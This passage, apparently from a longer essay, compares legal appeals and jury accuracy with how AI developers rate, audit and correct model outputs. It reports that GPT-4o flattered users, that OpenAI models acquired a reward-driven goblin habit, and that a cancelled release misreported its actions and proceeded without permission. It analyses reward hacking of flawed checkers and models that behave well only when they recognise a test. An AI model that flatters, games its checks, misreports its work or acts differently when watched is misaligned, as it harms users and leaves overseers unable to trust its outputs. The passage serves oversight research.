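There is still a good argument for appeals, which Shavell (1995) made in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. The parties often know things about the case that the court doesn't, including whether the verdict was wrong. If losing parties appeal mainly when the verdict was wrong, the higher court hears only a few cases, most of them wrongly decided, and can correct mistakes with little work.

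Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the condition for this to work:

expected gain if the verdict was wrong > cost of appealing > expected gain if it was right

Suppose juries wrongly decide 100 of 1,000 civil trials, each with $100,000 at stake. The appeal court reverses 60% of the wrong verdicts that reach it and 10% of the right ones. An appeal is then worth $60,000 to a loser whom the jury wronged and $10,000 to one who lost fairly. If appealing costs $20,000, only the 100 wronged losers appeal, and the number of correct outcomes rises from 900 to 960. If it costs only $5,000, every loser appeals, but adding a $10,000 fee would again deter those who lost fairly.

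If the same court reviewed all 1,000 verdicts, it would still correct 60 wrong ones, but it would also overturn 90 right ones, leaving 870 correct outcomes. So a second judge who is slightly worse than the first can do a lot of good by reviewing the cases that wronged losers appeal, but can do harm by reviewing the rest. The same goes for a second rater who can overrule the first.

In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Schwartz (1995) objected that this sorting would break down. If only wronged losers appealed, a rational judge would reverse every case, and then every loser would appeal. Shavell answers that judges are not allowed to treat the fact of an appeal as evidence. AI developers can solve the problem more neatly by mixing contested outputs with uncontested ones, so that the second rater can't tell which is which.

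The exonerees knew they hadn't committed the crime, so they had the knowledge that Shavell's argument requires. But the cost of appealing didn't deter the guilty, as his argument also requires. A guilty person facing decades in prison has every reason to appeal too, and everyone in both of Garrett's groups did. Some sorting may have happened later. Excluding death penalty cases, 31% of the exonerees went on to a further round of review in the state courts, against 15% of the comparison group, and 17% filed a federal petition, against 9%. Innocence may have made the exonerees more persistent, or persistent people may have been more likely to get a DNA test.

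### A mistake with no loser

When a rater accepts a wrong output, there is no losing party to appeal, because the only party is the model that produced it. The model may be able to detect the error, but it has no incentive to contest the rating. Comparing two outputs doesn't help, because the same model usually wrote both.

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) examines what happens when only one side can appeal. Suppose the correct award is $50,000 and an appeal costs $10,000. If both sides can appeal, a biased court judge can award anything from $40,000 to $60,000 without provoking an appeal. If only the plaintiff can appeal, the $40,000 minimum remains but there is no maximum. Similarly, if a developer let a model contest its low scores, the model would challenge unfair rejections, but every false positive would stand.

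American criminal courts have a similar imbalance, because the prosecution usually can't appeal an acquittal. Courts can defend this on the ground that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In training, nobody contests false positives, where a bad output is rated as good, and these tend to be the more harmful errors.

Someone else would have to appeal, as the loser does in court. Users are the obvious candidates, since they live with the results. A user whose program crashes knows it was faulty and has a reason to report it. But a user who likes a wrong answer won't complain, and a client may not discover a bad clause in a contract for years.

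Auditors paid to find errors have a motive to look for them, but they start without knowing what the losing party knows. Shavell contrasts appeals, in which an informed party monitors from below, with random checks, in which an uninformed party monitors from above. Random checks cost money even when nothing is wrong. They can also miss a rare trick, and an auditor who encounters one must still recognise it.

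A trained critic has a motive to challenge wrong ratings and sometimes knows enough to do so. But a critic rewarded for winning may object to everything, like a convict with nothing to lose by appealing. A fee for appeals like Shavell's would work much like the penalty for spurious critiques mentioned earlier, and would have the same weakness.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users did object to a model's behavior, much as a losing party appeals a verdict. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what probably went wrong. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been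 keeping flattery in check.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, although none of those used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' vague impression and launched the model.

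The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints that the model had supported delusions, and concern among AI experts and former executives.

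In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. In a second account on 2 May, it disclosed those doubts and called the launch a mistake. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when user tests looked good.

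Users who enjoyed the flattery helped get the update approved, and users who objected to it helped get it withdrawn. The objectors needed no special knowledge, because most people can recognise flattery. If the update had made the model a little worse at spotting dangerous drug interactions, and more confident about them, it might have passed the same tests, and far fewer users would have noticed.

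### Goblins, and a cancelled release

A less serious case shows how a mistake in a reward can persist after the model that first learned it is gone. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar manner, a check in November 2025 found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since that model's launch. The increase didn't seem alarming, and its cause remained unknown.

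The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Researchers compared training outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for nerdiness was higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures than for those that didn't. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, and some of the outputs that mentioned goblins ended up in later training data.

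OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it showed the same behavior, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. The repair took months, even though mentions of goblins are easy for people to notice and for software to count.

Later that year OpenAI cancelled a model's release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead without asking permission. Cancelling the release kept a promise OpenAI had made after the GPT-4o episode, but one case can't show how reliably it keeps that promise.

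### What developers can do that courts cannot

Developers have four remedies that courts lack or have only in a weak form. All four work best before anyone has acted on the faulty outputs.

| Remedy | Nearest thing in court | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Releasing a prisoner | Someone notices the error, and the developer has kept the old version and controls the copies in use |
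| Rate the same output again with a different rater | A new trial | The developer has kept the output, and the new rater doesn't share the first one's error |
| Rescore all the old outputs with a better judge | None | The developer has kept the outputs and scores, and a better judge exists |
| Retrain the model | None | Someone has found the cause, and the developer can remove the bad scores and whatever the model learned from them |

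A new trial is a poor analogy for a second rating, because witnesses forget and the lawyers have already seen each other's case. It also tends to repeat errors that any jury would make. Twelve of the exonerees in Garrett's study were retried by new juries after winning reversals. All twelve were convicted again, and two of them went through this twice. A developer who replaces one rater with another of the same kind should likewise expect errors to be repeated.

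Rescoring is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem first. If a new judge disagrees sharply with the old one about certain outputs, the developer knows where to look. Rescoring also takes little compute. At the speed of the AI judge that Plesner and colleagues timed, one chip could rescore the 1.2 million outputs of a training run like Liu and colleagues' in about a week. But Liu and colleagues also found a trick that fooled a stronger judge as well as the one used in training, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that an output is good.

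Retraining is the most thorough remedy because it can remove a bad habit rather than mask it with an instruction. But it also gives the model another chance to learn how to exploit the new judge. None of these remedies can undo what people have already done under the model's influence. Restoring the old GPT-4o, for example, didn't reverse any impulsive decisions that the flattering version had encouraged.

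### Visible and invisible errors

As long as people can see the errors, this difference makes AI rating look better than the courts. OpenAI replaced a faulty model for all its users within days. In Illinois, Ronnie Bullock spent eleven and a half years in prison for a rape he didn't commit, after two children wrongly identified him. The state appeals court rejected his challenge to the identification, two further state petitions failed, and a federal court dismissed his case on procedural grounds.

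When nobody can see the errors, the developer's remedies mostly go unused, and wrong ratings are harder to correct than wrong verdicts. Bullock knew that the verdict was wrong and kept saying so. When a superhuman proof has a hidden flaw, there may be nobody who knows that the rating is wrong, and people can mistake the lack of complaints for success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges in its discussion of alignment tests that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

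The courts' advantage here is small, however, because knowing the truth helped the exonerees so little until they had DNA evidence. If juries are reliable about expert testimony, that must be mostly because of the trial and not the appeal, so the missing appeal weakens the jury argument less than it first seemed to. Bullock went free only because the evidence that cleared him, which had been lost, was found again. His case suggests that developers should keep old outputs and ratings rather than delete them to save space, so that a better judge can review them later.

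## Checking verdicts against the truth

Ronnie Bullock's case is unusual because someone eventually learned the truth. Not knowing the truth after most trials is a problem for the jury argument even if raters are comparable to jurors, because the argument's first premise is that lay jurors reach acceptable verdicts on expert testimony. Centuries of verdicts support that premise only if we know roughly how many were right.

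### How many people sentenced to death were innocent

The best-known estimate of wrongful convictions comes from *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014). It covers death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine them far more thoroughly than other convictions. Death sentences are less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. About 95% of felony convictions come from plea bargains, which hardly anyone re-examines.

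American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) won exoneration in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. This percentage understates how many were innocent, because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row and more than a third had moved to ordinary prison sentences, after which the search for errors mostly stops. Once prisoners left death row, their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of its previous level.

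The researchers therefore used a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which allows for patients who leave a study early. It counts each prisoner only for as long as they face execution. Imagine that courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Over ten years 10 of them win exoneration, and then 490 move to ordinary prison. Of the 500 who remain, another 10 win exoneration in the next ten years. A simple count gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The estimator combines the two periods instead:

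1 − (990/1,000 × 490/500) ≈ 3%

With the real records, an estimated 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they stayed under threat of execution for 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). Gross and colleagues think at least this share of the people sentenced to death were innocent, since some innocent prisoners never prove it. A few of those exonerated may have been guilty, but even if one in ten were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7%.

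Gross and colleagues say that their 4.1% figure can't be generalised even to other crimes. It is an even worse guide to civil cases that depend on expert evidence. Nobody re-examines a lost malpractice suit for twenty years, and no DNA test can show whether a surgeon was negligent. Civil juries also use a lower standard of proof. The figure covers only convictions of innocent people, not acquittals of guilty ones, and it doesn't separate juries that misjudged an expert from juries that believed a lying eyewitness.

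In malpractice cases, researchers have used the opinions of other experts as a substitute for the truth. According to *Doctors & Juries*, a review of three decades of research, doctors win nearly all the cases that independent reviewers think they should win, and about half of those they should lose. If the reviewers are right, verdicts carry information about which doctors were careless, and that is enough for the jury argument. But the review also finds that doctors and their hired experts are better than patients and their experts at winning verdicts the reviewers disagree with.

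Court judges and juries can both be wrong about the same case, so their agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) examined 290 criminal trials in which judge and jury agreed 77% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree about that often whether each was right 87% of the time or only 13%.

### Giving raters questions with known answers

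Developers can test a rater on outputs they already know to be right or wrong, and count the mistakes. They can also hide these test items among ordinary work, so that the rater doesn't know which ones are tests. A court can't test juries by mixing staged cases in with real trials.

Knowing a rater's error rates makes even a mediocre rater useful. Suppose seeded items show that a rater accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and the rater then approves 69% of a model's new outputs. If *s* is the share of those outputs that are right:

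0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.69

This gives *s* = 70%. A court that convicts 69% of defendants can't work out how many were guilty, because it doesn't know its error rates.

Measuring small error rates takes many items. If a rater catches all 300 wrong outputs in a test, the developer can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate on outputs like those is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong outputs, and the rater must catch all of them. Seeded items also contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include.

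### Laypeople, a chatbot and an answer key

Researchers can also use known answers to test people who have help from AI. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed an experiment called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a model whose abilities lie between those of two groups of people, such as one that could give better medical advice than laypeople but worse than doctors. The laypeople try to get reliable advice from the model without help from doctors, and doctors assess the result at the end. This is close to the experiment the jury argument needs, because it combines lay judgment, a better-informed adviser that may be wrong, and an independent check.

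In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams. Another answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could question a chatbot as they liked.

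| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot were about 10 points more accurate than the chatbot alone, so they weren't simply copying it. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic. Unlike a lawyer questioning a witness, they could also erase the chatbot's memory of its previous answer by resetting the conversation, then ask again. On exam questions they did this twice per question on average.

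The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people in each group. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the chatbot did. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which no rater of superhuman outputs can expect. Participants were often sure of wrong answers. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions.

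A commenter on Cotra's post was pessimistic about sandwiching because businesses have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer for the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter expects an owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract. That may be true, but sandwiching would at least measure the difference.

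### What software can check in 2026

Verifiable rewards are now a standard part of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds retrieval and grounding, where software checks, for instance, whether a model has marked the right part of an image. Developers seldom publish how they divide training between these tasks and rated ones, so the share of each is hard to estimate.

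The range of tasks that programs can check is growing. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds tasks in which a model operates a computer. Each task comes with a program that must score the starting state 0 and a correctly finished state 1. A program can meet this requirement and still be a bad checker. If the task is to delete duplicate photos, a program that only tests whether fewer photos remain would meet it, but would also reward a model for deleting the wrong ones. The system therefore has a second stage that stress-tests the checkers and repairs them.

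Most open-ended work still can't be checked this way. Elasky and colleagues give creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples of fields where models lag. Long tasks are also hard to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that the difficulty of verifying what these systems did, rather than a lack of raw ability, often holds back their training.

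### Whether measured accuracy carries over

A rater's score on checkable tasks is useful only if it predicts how the rater will do on tasks that can't be checked. If the new outputs are more convincing when wrong, the rater who approved 69% of outputs might accept 60% of the wrong ones instead of 20%. A 69% approval rate would then mean that only 30% of the outputs are right, but the developer would still believe that 70% are.

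One reason to expect errors in this direction is that tasks are often checkable because mistakes in them leave traces, which raters can use too. A faulty program fails on some input, so both software and weak AI judges can catch it. A bad estimate of the strength of the soil under a dam may leave no trace until the dam moves. A rater's accuracy on programs would then overstate their accuracy on soil estimates.

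Much of the research has this bias built in. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that it chose most of its tasks partly because software could check them. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic puzzles for the same reason. They hypothesize that their results extend to less checkable fields, but say this needs more work.

Researchers can test transfer between two checkable tasks by pretending that they can't check one of them. Bowman and colleagues' results allow a small test of this kind, using calibration error, the average gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. Help from the chatbot cut this gap from 17 points to 7 on story questions but raised it from 6 points to 12 on exam questions. Someone who saw only the story results would have wrongly expected the chatbot to improve calibration on the exams too. Since its help had opposite effects on two sets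 of multiple-choice questions, it is hard to predict from either how it would affect people's judgments about a contract of several thousand pages.

AI judges can be less accurate on new questions, even of a familiar kind. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small AI judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on problems they had never seen than on new solutions to problems from the training set, by up to 10.2 percentage points. Some judges may have learned the answers to the training problems and so not needed to assess the reasoning. A developer who uses the same seeded items to train and test an AI judge could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy.

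### AI judges go out of date

Cotra hopes that methods that work in sandwiching will keep working when models become slightly better than the best human experts, and she sees no particular reason why they would stop at that point. But accuracy can decline well before then.

Singh and colleagues tested this by dividing models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained nine AI judges on the weaker models' solutions, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

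Training judges on the stronger models' solutions instead improved accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most of these judges did a little worse on the weaker models' solutions than on the stronger models'. Judges seem to do best on the kind of output they were trained on, so the subtler mistakes of stronger models are only part of the problem.

The judges' accuracy fell by a few points even though nobody had trained the stronger models to fool them. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that optimisation pressure would probably make the decline steeper. The remedy also needs ground truth, because Singh and colleagues used known answers to label the stronger models' solutions. Once a model has surpassed everyone who could label its solutions, the developer can't refresh the judge this way or measure how far its accuracy has fallen.

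### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Software checks can also be wrong, as when a faulty program passes every available test. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of a checker that relies on outdated facts and so rewards a model for confidently repeating something that is no longer true.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), the researchers worked out what happens when training continues with a flawed checker. They assume that it accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The share of all answers that are right is then:

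share right = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Suppose that during training the share of answers accepted rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 70%. The reward has nearly doubled, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 40% to 27%.

Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect this from the checker's scores, however complete the training records are. Consider two possible worlds, one in which every accepted answer is right and another in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same scores in both, so the model learns the same things and produces the same answers. The two records are therefore identical, even though correctness rises with the reward in the first world and may be falling in the second. Telling the worlds apart requires information about correctness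 from a source other than the checker.

Early gains in correctness may not last either. In one of their simulations, 30% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and correctness improved for a while before it declined. When 10% were wrong at the start, correctness kept improving, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

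The remedy was to audit some or all of the accepted answers against the truth and use the results to steer training away from the wrong ones. The model's answers were 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% correct when only a quarter were. So a developer may not need to know the truth about every accepted answer. But auditing a quarter of them is still a lot of work if a run scores 1.2 million outputs, and these results came from audits that were never wrong.

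The researchers designed this task so that training would go wrong, by planting the hint and training the model to copy it in some of its answers before the main training began. Training often still works when errors are harder to exploit, as it did with the cheap AI judges that Plesner and colleagues tested. The outcome probably depends on whether the model can find an error that is rewarded every time. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't determine from the scores alone whether the model has found one.

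### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Seeded items measure ordinary performance only if the model and the rater treat them like ordinary work. A human rater who spots one may take more care over it. A model that spots one could answer it honestly but give merely persuasive answers elsewhere, which would make both the model and the rater look reliable.

Cotra discusses a version of this objection, in which a model behaves well in training because it knows it is in training, and causes harm later. She accepts that sandwiching isn't designed to deal with this, and is very uncertain how much it would help. She hopes that milder cases will appear first, in models too weak to do serious damage, so that researchers can study them.

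Developers can make tests harder to recognise by choosing them after the model has answered. They can draw a random sample of the model's real outputs, instead of planting special questions, and pay experts to check whether those outputs were right. When the model writes an answer, nothing marks it for checking, because nobody has chosen the sample yet.

Even so, there are questions that nobody can settle, and a model may find these much easier to recognise than tests. It could then be careful about code and arithmetic, less careful about the long-term effects of a drug, and still pass every audit. The model wouldn't have to plan this, because training that penalises errors only where checks can find them would teach it to be careful in those places.

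### The truth is scarce where raters matter most

All four obstacles are worst on the same tasks. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the answers can train on them directly and doesn't need a rater. A developer needs a rater when it doesn't know the answers, but then it can't measure the rater's accuracy. Its advantage over the courts is therefore greatest on maths problems and smallest on the legal, medical and scientific judgments that make the comparison with juries interesting.

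The problem is less severe when answers are expensive but obtainable. Training may need a million scores, but a useful test of a rater needs only a few hundred. If a team of lawyers takes a month to verify one long contract, no developer could train on their verdicts alone, but a large company could pay for enough of them to estimate a rater's error rate. The hard cases are the ones where nobody can find the answer. There are three main proposals for handling some of these.

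One way to check a verdict is to wait and see whether the forecast comes true or the patient recovers. This works well when results arrive soon and have a clear cause, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose raters approve 100 dams that each supposedly have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and the real risk is ten times higher. There is still a 37% chance that none of them fails in ten years. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, so the results will measure raters' accuracy on outputs unlike the current ones. Waiting also tends to reveal only mistaken approvals, because when a rater rejects a good dam design, nobody builds the dam and discovers the mistake.

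Another way to check raters' verdicts is to use questions from the past. A developer could train a model only on text written before a certain date, ask it something that scientists settled later, and see whether raters who don't know the outcome can tell its good answers from its bad ones. These questions were once impossible to check, so they resemble the hard cases better than exam questions do. But a single later document in the training data can reveal the answer, and raters may remember it. The model also has to learn from less text, which may make it weaker than the one the developer wants to oversee. Finally, the method only works for questions that somebody managed to settle.

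Machine-checked proofs go furthest, because they can establish that a superhuman argument is valid even if no person can follow it. In mathematics, this can remove the need for a rater. Elsewhere, someone has to turn what people want into a precise statement, and a model can prove a statement that doesn't capture what they wanted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software can prove that a program meets its specification. The model quickly learned to earn more reward, but the paper warns that the reward measured success with the checking software, not necessarily progress on the original tasks. A client's wishes for a contract are much harder to specify than a program. For a dam, a machine could confirm that the design is safe if the soil is as strong as the engineers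 assumed, but someone would still have to test the soil.
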